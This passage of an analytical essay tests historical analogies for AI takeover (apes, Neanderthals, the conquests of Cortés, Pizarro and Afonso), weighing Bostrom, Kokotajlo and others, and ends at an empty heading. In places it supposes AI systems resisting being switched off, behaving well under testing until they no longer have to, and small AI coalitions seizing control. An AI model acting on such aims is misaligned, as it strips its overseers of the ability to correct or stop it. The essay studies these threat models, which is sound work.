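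The study's experimenters were human, which may have helped the children on the social tests. A general advantage might also appear only later in childhood, when it would be hard to isolate because older children have absorbed more culture. Still, the study is good evidence that the human lead begins with social learning.

This does not refute step 1(b) as AI Impacts words it, because imitating others and reading their intentions are cognitive abilities. Herrmann told the Los Angeles Times, in *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, that people need these skills to acquire language and mathematics. Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, similarly separates general cognitive skills, social skills such as recognizing faces, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He thinks chimpanzees are fairly good at the first two kinds but seriously lack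 the third, so on this view only certain minds can have culture.

The finding does restrict what "cognitive abilities" can mean in the argument. AI Impacts points out that a calculator is better at sums than any human but has no power over anyone, so it matters which abilities are superior. If the important ones are those that let a population accumulate knowledge, the ape case is evidence about populations whose members learn from one another and has little bearing on what one brilliant system could do alone. Of the routes to power that Bales and colleagues describe, the ape case fits large numbers of cooperating AIs better than a single AI that prevails through its own ability.

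AI systems might be very good at accumulating knowledge. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read, and developers can copy a trained system, whereas nobody can copy an educated person. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among AIs to matter a great deal on the way to superintelligence. The LessWrong post agrees that AIs may be much better than people at preserving and passing on knowledge, but questions whether this would matter as much as the difference between doing it and hardly doing it at all. Another commenter on the post adds that someone with the code and computing power for a large language model in 1950 might not have got much out of it, because there was no internet to train it on. The model's advantage comes largely from human culture, which humans also have.

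### Other pairs of species

Humans and chimpanzees are only one pair of species. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* considers others, starting with chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees are cleverer, but they don't control what happens to leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them. The author knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls it, or even lives there in safety. AI Impacts makes the same objection with elephants and moths.

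A defender can reply that these gaps are too small, or of the wrong kind. Perhaps intelligence brings little control until a species can make weapons or store knowledge, and a great deal after that. The post takes much the same view, that some qualitative divide separates humans from all other animals. This explains the leopards, but it weakens the analogy, because humans and AI systems would be on the same side of that divide, while chimpanzees are on the other. For the ape case to repeat, there would have to be a second divide with AI beyond it. The first divide isn't evidence for a second, and the post treats whether there is one as an open question.

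In the *Noema* article *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, go further and deny that superior intelligence is the key factor when one species drives another extinct. Apart from extinctions caused by humans, they know of no case in which a more intelligent species wiped out a less intelligent one. There are cases of the reverse. When plants spread in the Late Devonian, they changed the atmosphere, which may have helped cause a mass extinction that eliminated three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

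The Devonian plants show that a species doesn't need intelligence to destroy others. That is compatible with the power premise, which is only that a large enough advantage in intelligence is sufficient. The leopards are a better counterexample because the more intelligent animal is present and doesn't win. Richards and colleagues' remark about human-caused extinctions means that the pattern has only one clear instance, but that instance is the only species with anything like our intelligence.

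They then list the ways one species has driven another extinct, which are competing for resources, hunting or over-consumption, and changing the climate or habitat. They argue that none applies to AI as it stands, since people supply AI systems with energy and chips, AI can't physically hunt anyone, and people control its effect on the climate. This is itself an argument by analogy. It depends on the assumptions that AI could only cause extinction in ways that species have caused it before, and that a superintelligence would stay as dependent on people as the systems they describe. They acknowledge the problem with the second assumption. They write that if mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making were all fully automated, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous. They expect this to take a long time and to give people many chances to intervene.

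A commenter on the LessWrong post raises a different doubt, from game theory. In most real conflicts both sides can lose, but people who expect the cleverer side to win often have chess in mind, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves both die. A driver who visibly commits to going straight beats a rational opponent, whose best response is then to swerve. Making that commitment takes no great intelligence, so the less intelligent driver can win.

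The example shows that being better at planning doesn't guarantee victory in every kind of conflict. It doesn't help explain what happened to the apes, who had nothing to threaten humans with. Such a commitment could help humans only if they could still seriously harm a superintelligent AI, and a cleverer opponent might anticipate the commitment and make its own first.

### Dependence and mutual benefit

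Richards and colleagues think cooperation is much more likely than competition because AI needs people to maintain it. A superintelligence would presumably recognize this and try to preserve humanity, much as humans have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

Species with very unequal abilities sometimes benefit each other. People could probably exterminate honeybees if they made it a priority, but bees pollinate crops, so people breed them and treat their diseases. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young. The wolves seem to catch rodents more easily there, and they usually leave the infants alone. Communication could make such arrangements more common, and people can talk with AI systems. Katja Grace has argued that humans don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them, even though ants could do useful work in places that people can't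 reach.

The ape comparison leaves out the real possibility of mutual benefit, since humans never needed gorillas. But mutual benefit lasts only as long as each side is useful to the other. Horses worked for people for thousands of years, and their number in the United States collapsed when engines replaced them in the twentieth century. Being useful also doesn't keep a species in control of its future. Beekeepers, for example, decide where their bees' hives go. An AI could look after people very well because it needs them, and there could still be an existential catastrophe in the sense that includes permanent loss of human control.

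Richards and colleagues also rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, a premise they might not want to share with the people they criticize. They think a superintelligence would protect humanity because it would need humans to keep running. But if staying in operation gives an AI a reason to protect people while it depends on them, it also gives the AI a reason to become less dependent on them and to resist people who might switch it off.

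### What humans wanted

AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it. Humans and other apes compete mostly for forest. People clear it for farms, timber and mines, and hunters kill apes for meat, though hardly any of these people want apes to die out.

The ape case does almost nothing to answer Thorstad's doubts about the instrumental convergence thesis, which concerns agents with very different final goals. Farmers, loggers and miners need land for different purposes, but their final goals are similar. Like most humans, they want food, comfort, status and security for their children, because natural selection shaped all of them. Some people also want land and wealth for their own sake. To test the thesis against history, we would need to see whether several dominant species with unrelated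 goals all cleared the forest, but there has been only one dominant species.

The analogy does answer a more naive objection, that an AI would have to hate people to harm them. Gorillas lost their habitat to people who had the power to take it and gave the gorillas little thought.

The number of mountain gorillas, however, has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand, because governments and conservation groups paid for rangers and vets and because tourists pay to see them. More people cared about the gorillas and acted on it, while humans remained just as intelligent relative to gorillas. This recovery shows why step 2 of AI Impacts' reconstruction needs the missing premise about what the new dominant "species" wants.

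Most people who use the comparison rely on theory for the premise that AIs' goals will conflict with human interests. In his conclusion, Ngo argues that AI goals will be misaligned by default because human desires are complex and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Bostrom imagines an AI told to make people smile, which eventually takes over the world and puts electrodes in their faces. Carlsmith says in a footnote that, if there is time, he might add that people won't be able to stop superintelligent AIs *if* those AIs end up with goals that conflict with human interests. None of these steps draws on apes, so the comparison gives readers who reject the theoretical argument about goals no reason to reconsider.

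### From apes to AI

The case therefore assumes that AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours. It supports a limited form of the power premise, that a population that accumulates knowledge can end up controlling what happens to one that accumulates hardly any. This is useful evidence for a reader who had thought physical strength or numbers would matter more. It doesn't settle whether the same would happen between people and AI systems, where several of the causes look different.

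The most obvious difference is that apes did not design humans. Russell's gorillas create humanity by accident, whereas Carlsmith concedes that with AI "we get to build the aliens in question". Developers choose what to train a system on, and they can test it before deciding whether to release it. These advantages are large if the tests reveal the system's goals, but much smaller if it can behave well until it no longer has to.

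Apes also had no idea what was happening to them. They couldn't have conceived of a plan against humanity, and there is no record of chimpanzees making one. Yet Bostrom says chimpanzees never flicked humanity's off switch because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. People have been discussing how to control AI for decades, and can use AI systems to help control it. Their awareness might not be enough, but the apes' failure is poor evidence that it won't be, because apes never had it.

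Other differences make AI look more formidable. Bostrom notes that a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second while a transistor switches billions of times, that signals in a computer can travel at up to the speed of light, and that a computer can be as large as a warehouse. These facts might justify expecting a wider gap than the one between humans and chimpanzees, but the comparison between the two species adds no support for that expectation. Human neurons are not millions of times faster than a chimpanzee's, so the history of the two species is not evidence of what an advantage of that kind would achieve.

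## Modern humans and Neanderthals

Bostrom asked why neither the chimpanzees nor the Neanderthals had flicked humanity's off switch. They "certainly had reasons", as AI Impacts quotes him, but he thought humans had planned better than both. A contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) wrote that humans presumably suppressed the Neanderthals violently, and that a superintelligence might remove us just as unpleasantly.

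Neanderthals could be a much more useful case than apes. They made stone tools, controlled fire and hunted large animals, and their brains were about as big as ours. If they died out because modern humans could plan better, then a fairly modest edge in intelligence was enough to eliminate a capable rival. That would help with the vaguest part of the power premise, how large an advantage has to be. The ape comparison is also weakened by the fact that humans accumulate knowledge and apes hardly do, but Neanderthals probably accumulated it too.

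The Neanderthal analogy supports the argument for AI catastrophe only if Neanderthals were less intelligent than the modern humans who replaced them and disappeared for that reason. Researchers dispute both claims, but the dates are less controversial. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years and vanished about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading into Europe.

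### Were Neanderthals less intelligent?

*Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) reviewed eleven published explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Eight of them credit modern humans with some superior skill or way of life, such as full language, better weapons, a broader diet or larger social networks. The other three are modern humans' larger numbers, a cold climate and a volcanic eruption. Villa and Roebroeks compared Neanderthals only with modern humans who lived between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. Comparing them with the later cave painters of Europe would have been unfair, because the painters had the benefit of thousands of years of further invention.

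Neanderthals in Italy were making glue from birch bark by about 200,000 years ago, which requires heating the bark to between 340 and 400°C without letting air in. Some archaeologists took a later glue, made by modern humans in South Africa around 70,000 years ago, as a sign of abstract reasoning that Neanderthals lacked. It was a mixture of plant gum, beeswax and ochre that fixed stone points to handles and had to be dried carefully over a fire. Neanderthals also ate birds, rabbits, plants and aquatic foods, though the standard view had been that they lived on large game. Villa and Roebroeks concluded that none of the eleven explanations had adequate archaeological support.

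This removes many of the reasons for believing in a gap, but it doesn't show that there was none. Villa and Roebroeks acknowledge that stone and bone are poor evidence about language or memory. A modest difference in how fast people learned would make the case interesting, but it might leave no trace at all.

The best archaeological evidence for a gap between modern humans and Neanderthals comes from Europe. Around and after the time of the replacement, population densities there rose by a factor of two to ten in many places, art became far more common and tools became more complex. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) suggests that this burst of culture may have resulted from the two groups meeting and from modern humans moving into new territory, rather than being the reason modern humans replaced Neanderthals.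 If modern humans had brought a decisive cultural advantage out of Africa, we would expect to find signs of it along their route. But in the Levant, the tools that the two groups made before the replacement are indistinguishable, and in Siberia and East Asia, the full set of new behaviours appeared only 10,000 to 20,000 years later.

A larger population can also produce a richer culture even if its members are no more able. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* describes a feedback in which more people can sustain more techniques, which feed more people. Two populations of equal ability can therefore settle at very different sizes and levels of culture.

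Evidence from biology would be more direct. The archaeologist Richard Klein has proposed that a mutation affecting the brain preceded the main expansion out of Africa. Kolodny and Feldman wrote in 2017 that comparisons of genes and skulls had produced no unequivocal evidence that modern humans had a cognitive advantage. One later candidate is a gene called TKTL1, whose modern human version differs from the Neanderthal version by one amino acid. In 2022, researchers in Dresden found that the modern version led to more neurons in ferret embryos and lab-grown brain tissue. But some people alive today carry the older version, and extra neurons in a developing cortex don't establish a difference in thinking.

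Modern humans lived in the Levant between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago, where they buried their dead and wore ornaments. The only known human fossils from the region between 80,000 and 47,000 years ago are of Neanderthals. Unless this is just a gap in the fossil record, modern humans disappeared from the Levant and Neanderthals lived on there. If intelligence explains why modern humans later replaced Neanderthals, we also need to explain why they didn't do so the first time. Klein's mutation would explain this, but so would a change in population size or culture.

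### Replacement without an advantage

Kolodny and Feldman also built a model to test whether modern humans needed an advantage to replace Neanderthals. The model gives neither species an advantage and starts with bands of Neanderthals in Europe and bands of modern humans in Africa. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another band on the same continent, of either species, takes its place. Occasionally a band from Africa migrates to Europe, where it may take over a vacant territory or die out.

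If migration only goes from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals always die out eventually, even if neither group has an advantage. The number of bands of each group in Europe drifts up and down by chance. If modern humans disappear from Europe, more arrive later from Africa, but if the Neanderthals disappear, no more arrive to replace them.

Replacement by drift could take far too long, so Kolodny and Feldman compared the model with an estimated 12,000 years of coexistence. If Europe could support 5,000 people in bands of 50, drift would be fast enough as long as a territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years. Replacement would take longer with more bands, and estimates of the Neanderthal population range from 5,000 to 70,000. But drift was still fast enough under most of the combinations of values that Kolodny and Feldman considered plausible.

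With ten times as many bands in Africa and equal numbers of bands migrating in each direction, Neanderthals took over in only about a tenth of the simulations. Small differences in ability hardly matter here because chance outweighs them in small populations, so Neanderthals could have disappeared even if they were slightly better adapted than modern humans.

This shows only what could have happened. The one-way migration and the larger African population are assumptions, and a defender of the power premise could argue that modern humans were numerous and kept coming because they were more intelligent. They may have been, but Africa is also much larger than Europe and was warmer during the ice age, so a larger population there can be explained without greater intelligence.

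In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019), Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations without modern humans. They based the Neanderthals' births, deaths and susceptibility to inbreeding on data from modern humans, so inferiority to modern humans couldn't explain any extinction in the model. They started with populations of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 and ran ten simulations of 10,000 years for each setting.

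Inbreeding alone endangered only the populations of 50. Allee effects were much more dangerous. These are the ways in which low numbers reduce reproduction, for example because people can't find mates or get enough help with children. Vaesen and colleagues modelled them with the equation

E = p₀ × N/(N + A)

Here E is the fraction of women who give birth in a given year, p₀ is what that fraction would be without the effect, N is the population and A is the strength of the effect. In the simulations, p₀ was 0.33, or one birth every three years. A population of 1,000 died out in all ten simulations once A reached 301, which lowers the fraction to about 0.25, or one birth every four years. When A was 200, which gives one birth every 3.6 years, at least one of the ten simulations ended in extinction. Average intervals between births among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so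 four years is not unusual.

*Living on the edge*, another demographic study, also suggests that a small change could have wiped out the Neanderthals. In its model, a drop of less than 1.5 per cent in the survival of the youngest children was enough to do so within 2,000 years.

However, nobody knows what A was for Neanderthals. Some hunter-gatherers manage with intervals longer than four years, presumably because fewer of their children die. The model also has trouble explaining why Neanderthals died out just after modern humans arrived, because genetic studies suggest that Neanderthal populations had already been small for hundreds of thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues answer that small populations can survive for a long time by luck, and that modern humans may have hastened the end simply by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another. I find the second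 explanation more convincing, and it makes modern humans a cause of the disappearance without requiring them to have been cleverer than Neanderthals.

A third possibility is that Neanderthals were absorbed into the modern human population. Villa and Roebroeks favour a version of this, combined with low Neanderthal numbers, citing an estimate that Neanderthal ancestry makes up 1.5 to 2.1 per cent of the genomes of people outside Africa. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculated how long absorption would take if small groups of modern humans kept joining Neanderthal communities. If newcomers make up 1 per cent of a community each time they arrive, the Neanderthal share of its ancestry after n arrivals is 0.99ⁿ, or about 5 per cent after 300 arrivals. At one arrival every 50 years, that takes 15,000 years.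 The full model gives 10,000 to 30,000 years for almost complete replacement, again with neither group having an advantage, but it assumes a practically unlimited supply of modern humans.

Residents can also absorb newcomers. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, proposes that Neanderthals themselves arose when people with a new way of making stone tools expanded into Europe between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago and interbred with the locals, who contributed about 95 per cent of the resulting population's ancestry. Reich argues only that this is feasible, but if he is right, an earlier wave of newcomers with better technology left little ancestry behind.

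### The case for an advantage

*Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) reached a different conclusion with a more detailed model. Axel Timmermann, a climate physicist, simulated both groups spreading across a map as the ice-age climate changed. Abrupt climate shifts mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but he got a realistic extinction only when he made modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food. In a statement from his institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, he says it is no coincidence that Neanderthals disappeared when modern humans were spreading, and he calls this the first major extinction that our species caused.

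This is the best support for Bostrom's use of the case. It also challenges the neutral models, which have to treat the timing as partly luck or explain it by population numbers. An earlier study, *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008), reports that the two groups used similar environments, which competition would require.

But an advantage in getting food isn't necessarily an advantage in intelligence. Archaeology's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020) lists Timmermann's suggestions: better hunting techniques, stronger immune systems and higher birth rates. Only better hunting techniques have much to do with intelligence, and even those might have come from accumulated practice. So a simulation in which modern humans need an advantage doesn't show what that advantage was.

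In the newest large simulation study (*Science Advances*, November 2026), Vidal-Cordasco, Rodríguez-Gómez and Marín-Arroyo emphasize population size. They reconstructed Europe's food supply in thousand-year steps from 55,000 to 27,000 years ago. According to RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales*, they found that Neanderthals could no longer recover from setbacks once modern humans occupied the places where recovery would have happened. ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026) adds that connections between Neanderthal groups had helped them survive environmental change. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (Anthropology & Primatology, 2026) reports that climate rarely wiped out the Neanderthals in the simulations unless the incoming population grew large.

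So modern humans probably contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance by taking food and space and by isolating Neanderthal groups from one another. A population can do all of this by being large, and these results don't show whether modern humans became numerous through superior intelligence.

Ancient DNA has weakened the case for inbreeding as an alternative explanation. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* argued from the anomalies that inbreeding played a role in the extinction. But Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, describes a study of 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago, close to the time of the extinction. The study found almost no mating between close relatives. Benjamin Peter, one of the geneticists involved, said that this population did not seem to be dying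 out.

The result weakens Vaesen and colleagues' account less than it might appear to, because their own simulations had already found that inbreeding was not the main cause. It is evidence against the idea that all Neanderthals were dying out before modern humans reached them. Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum in London told Day that genes flowed only from late Neanderthals into modern humans, and he suspects that Neanderthal groups were losing fertile members to neighbouring modern humans. That would support absorption in general, but not Amadei and colleagues' version, in which modern humans join the Neanderthals.

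### Inferring inferiority from extinction

Many people take it for granted that Neanderthals were less intelligent, even though the direct evidence is thin. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* traces this belief to the assumption that our ancestors must have been superior because they survived. According to the paper, most researchers went on looking for some small difference even as genetic research kept revealing similarities. Kolodny and Feldman likewise criticize studies for presupposing an advantage and then trying to identify it. Vaesen and colleagues note that models that assume modern human superiority have, "not surprisingly", confirmed that Neanderthals would probably have died out.

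For the argument about AI, this assumption is fatal. The reasoning would go as follows.

1. Neanderthals disappeared after meeting modern humans.
2. So Neanderthals were less intelligent.
3. So a less intelligent population disappeared after meeting a more intelligent one.
4. So intelligence brings power over those who have less of it.

The step from 1 to 2 works only if the less intelligent side tends to lose, which is roughly what step 4 concludes. A reader who accepts the power premise on other grounds may reasonably take the extinction as a hint that Neanderthals were less intelligent, but can't then use the Neanderthals as evidence for that premise.

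A later replacement shows how unreliable the inference is. Farmers from the Near East began spreading into Europe about 7,500 years ago and over time largely displaced the hunter-gatherers who lived there. About 16 per cent of maternal lineages in Central Europe today come from those hunter-gatherers. As Villa and Roebroeks point out, nobody explains this replacement by saying that the hunter-gatherers, who belonged to our own species, were less intelligent.

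People may also read their own worries into the Neanderthals' extinction. *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties* (Sahlins and Osborne, 2026) connects theories of the extinction with the fears of the societies that produced them. The theory that cleverer newcomers caused it could easily reflect current fears about AI. The theory may still be true, but this possible bias is a reason to want evidence that doesn't start from the fact that Neanderthals died out.

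Such evidence would have to include a measure of Neanderthal intelligence that doesn't depend on their having died out. This could be a set of genetic differences with known, substantial effects on learning or planning, or a consistent difference between the two groups' tools from before they met. The evidence would also have to connect that difference to the replacement.

DNA from the modern humans who lived in the Levant 100,000 years ago might one day help test Klein's explanation. If they lacked brain-related variants that the later, successful migrants had, his explanation would be much more plausible. If the two groups did not differ in these variants, the later migrants' success would more likely be due to numbers, culture or luck. DNA survives badly in warm climates, so we may never get this evidence.

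### From Neanderthals to AI

In using this case, Bostrom assumes that Neanderthals were less intelligent than modern humans and that they disappeared for this reason. The second assumption applies the power premise to a particular event. Large numbers of modern humans, repeated migration and interbreeding could have caused the disappearance, so it would be fairly likely even if the premise were false. It is therefore weak evidence for the premise. The case also does not support the proxy premise or the instrumental convergence thesis, because the newcomers were people who wanted much the same food and shelter as the Neanderthals.

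Unlike the ape comparison, the Neanderthal case is evidence that an intelligent, adaptable population with a very long record of survival can disappear after a similar population moves in, perhaps without any great gap in ability and without anyone intending it. This is a reason not to take much comfort from humanity's own record of survival. Like the ape comparison, the Neanderthal case is more relevant to AI systems that become very numerous than to a single brilliant one.

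Even this account of the Neanderthals' replacement doesn't transfer easily to AI. In the neutral models, modern humans replace the Neanderthals because they keep arriving from a place the Neanderthals don't control. Copies of an AI system come from developers and data centres, which people could in principle shut down, at least until the systems can maintain themselves. Absorption through interbreeding also has no close counterpart in AI. Replacing the Neanderthals took thousands of years, so no Neanderthal could have seen the overall trend. People can count AI systems and watch the number grow, though they might not act on what they saw.

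## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell little more than two years after a few hundred Spaniards landed in Mexico, and several of them wrote about it. The Neanderthals, by contrast, disappeared over thousands of years and left no account. The conquest also looks more like what people fear from AI, because a small group of newcomers overcame a large, organized society that knew it was under attack and fought back.

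Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, compared these conquests to an AI takeover in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He was answering people who think an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and by 1521 he and his allies had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor in an ambush, and later took the city of Cuzco with the help of some Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, set out in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed this plan by 1513, which overstates his success. Afonso took Goa and Malacca, but his 1513 attack on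 Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquests partly to technology. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, but their armoured soldiers could still be killed and their gunpowder was limited. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He therefore adds a second cause, "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which he thinks came from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for a century. He argues that if modest advantages like these were enough, a small AI with a modest lead might take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances.

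He wrote that he was not a historian and that a few case studies, though suggestive, don't "prove anything about AI".

### The dispute about disease

The essay said little about disease, and Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that disease was the main cause. Smallpox and other Old World diseases eventually killed perhaps 90 per cent or more of the native population of the Americas. An epidemic killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war. Africans had long lived with many of the same diseases as Europeans, and Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria. Barnett concluded that people worried about AI should think about engineered pandemics, and that we can learn little from the conquests about what a small strategic advantage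 can do.

Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease. He also thought the numbers were too lopsided for disease to matter much. If defenders who were 10,000 times stronger than the invaders on paper lost 90 per cent of their people, they would still be 1,000 times stronger, and their defeat would be almost as surprising.

Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because it also loses its chain of command. He could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if 90 per cent of Spaniards had just died. Another commenter suggested that on Barnett's view the loss of power would be more like 99.9 per cent. That loss would leave the defenders in the example above only ten times stronger than the invaders, and a better-armed force with local allies might well beat them.

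The evidence from Mexico mostly favours Kokotajlo. Cortés had already allied with Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs, and entered Tenochtitlan when smallpox arrived in 1520 with a Spanish force sent to arrest him. The epidemic struck his allies as well as his enemies, and Kokotajlo recalls that the first wave killed about half the population, not 90 per cent. The defenders still held out through a 75-day siege, according to Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*. Peru fits Barnett's account better, because an epidemic there had killed the top leaders and started a war of succession, and Pizarro captured the winner.

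Kokotajlo at first accepted part of the criticism and limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He dropped this limit after reading three long histories. Before reading one of them, he recorded his predictions and their probabilities in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, so that he couldn't bend the facts to suit his theory afterwards. He concluded, for example, that Cortés would have had at least a 10 per cent chance of winning without disease, partly because Cortés "actually ruled all Mexico for several months" before it arrived.

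This was a good way to test a theory, but the book was William Prescott's history from the 1840s, which relied heavily on the conquerors' own accounts. The historian Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that Cortés probably didn't rule Mexico in those months. He claimed to have arrested the emperor, Moctezuma, within a week or so of arriving in November 1519. But he sent nobody news of this for months, although his men could build ships, and several sources point to an arrest the following April. He also had a legal reason to backdate it. The Spanish king could annex only territory that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so if Moctezuma had submitted early, the later resistance counted as rebellion.

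If Townsend is right, Cortés was a guest for most of that time. When the city turned on the Spaniards, before smallpox had reached it, they fled, losing 400 to 600 men and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. They won only after the epidemic, when they returned with far more allies and a small fleet. Because they had these other advantages, the sequence doesn't show that disease was decisive, but it removes one of Kokotajlo's reasons for thinking that it wasn't.

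Disease may have mattered more after the siege. In another discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo suggested that disease might have helped the Spaniards betray their allies and dominate the region, and that later epidemics left native populations too small to compete with European settlers. An existential catastrophe involves a permanent loss of control, so how the Spaniards kept power matters at least as much to the argument about AI as how they took one city.

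### Allies at Tenochtitlan

The historian Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the people attacking the city. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many had until recently been subjects of the empire. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* gives Cortés 900 to 1,300 infantry, 86 to 96 cavalry, 16 guns and 80,000 native allies, against 100,000 to 300,000 defenders. On those figures, Spaniards made up 1.2 to 1.7 per cent of the attackers. Kokotajlo's upper estimate of 200,000 allies would lower the share to about half of one per cent.

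These allies made their own decisions. In one battle in late June 1521, the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 others, whom they executed on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the allies then went home. They returned in July, when the defenders were retreating. At the end there were about a thousand Spaniards in Mexico, and Restall thinks the city-states of Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were better placed than the Spaniards to control the region. Spanish campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years.

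Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books that share much of this view. He calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated massive empires, which is roughly the question Kokotajlo began with. The books instead explain how the many groups involved came to fight on the same side, each for its own reasons. Stefan Rinke, who wrote one of the books, sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamericans.

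This makes the case an example of a small group becoming important within a large coalition, whose other members came under the rule of the group's countrymen over the following decades. Cortés started with a tiny share of the power in Mexico, so he is still a counterexample to the idea that a group must begin with more power than everyone else. But the winning and losing armies were of roughly the same order of magnitude. Kokotajlo saw this possibility for AI, and suggested imagining a war between humans and humans with AI advisers, in which the second side wins and the advisers somehow end up in charge. That scenario is closer to what happened in Mexico than a war between people and machines, and it overlaps with the route to power in which humans hand control to AI.

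### How much better the technology was

Allies were important, but Spanish technology may be why they joined. Before the Tlaxcalans sided with Cortés, they fought him, and he reported burning more than ten of their villages. Townsend argues that local peoples quickly saw that they couldn't protect their civilians from the Spaniards, and that ships could bring more Spaniards. The Spaniards were nearly invincible on open ground. Local archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spanish gunner, but their arrows rarely got through metal armour. When Cortés marched back towards the capital after his expulsion, his men fought for several weeks before he recorded the first Spanish death of the campaign.

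Historians disagree about how much weight to give technology. Dyck reports that R. Alan Covey, writing about Peru, plays it down and gives examples of Incas capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. These examples show that the Incas were adapting fast, though a few captured horses weren't enough to form a cavalry. Townsend's account also explains why the Spanish were such attractive partners to factions that hated the Aztecs. Mexico had always had such factions, so the emphasis on alliances leaves that question open.

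But if Townsend is right, Kokotajlo is wrong to call the advantage small. After his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses first among the Spaniards' technologies, followed by steel armour and steel weapons, and he thought ships might belong near the top for Mexico. Guns mattered less. Europeans and Asians had used horses and steel since ancient times, but the Aztecs had never faced either. A victory with such tools is evidence of what a large military advantage can do, but much weaker evidence that an AI slightly ahead of its rivals could win.

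Afonso is supposed to fill this gap, since he fought states that had gunpowder and sometimes more cannons than he did. J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, explains Portuguese success differently. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' summary of his book *Empires of the Weak*, he thinks Europeans gained supremacy at sea "by default", because the major land powers cared little about war and trade there. Europeans were usually deferential to the great Asian empires on land. Afonso's victories were still remarkable, and Malacca was a city-state fighting for its existence, not an empire's distant, expendable outpost. But he held ports and didn't take over any of the large empires around them.

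### Looking for failures

Kokotajlo denied that he had picked his cases to suit his conclusion. He had never heard of Afonso when he began writing. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be similar stories from the same period, went looking, and found one. A successful prediction deserves some credit, but he was looking for another conqueror who had won. To learn how often small forces with better tools succeed, we also need to count the ones that failed.

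The Spanish and Portuguese also often failed. Portugal and the Habsburgs committed many men and much money to North Africa and gained little, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*. In 1698 the Omanis captured Portuguese Mombasa despite its European-style fortifications. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, led an expedition to seize the north of the Inca empire. Many of the people he took with him died in the snow of the Andes, and when he arrived, a rival Spaniard was already there.

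Both sides of the dispute about disease appeal to Africa. Kokotajlo argued that if disease kept Europeans out, their failure there wasn't military and so doesn't count against his theory. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, another review of Sharman, attributes the failure to disease and to the military and political strength of the local peoples. The second cause does count against Kokotajlo's theory. It also fits Sharman's broader claim, in *Myths of military revolution*, that the innovations usually credited with European superiority in war were missing from overseas expeditions.

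Kokotajlo concluded only that such conquests are "occasionally" possible. This evidence doesn't refute that conclusion, but it makes it less worrying. Before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans met strong states on several continents but built large land empires only in the Americas, the one place where the inhabitants had neither steel nor immunity to smallpox.

### From better tools to greater intelligence

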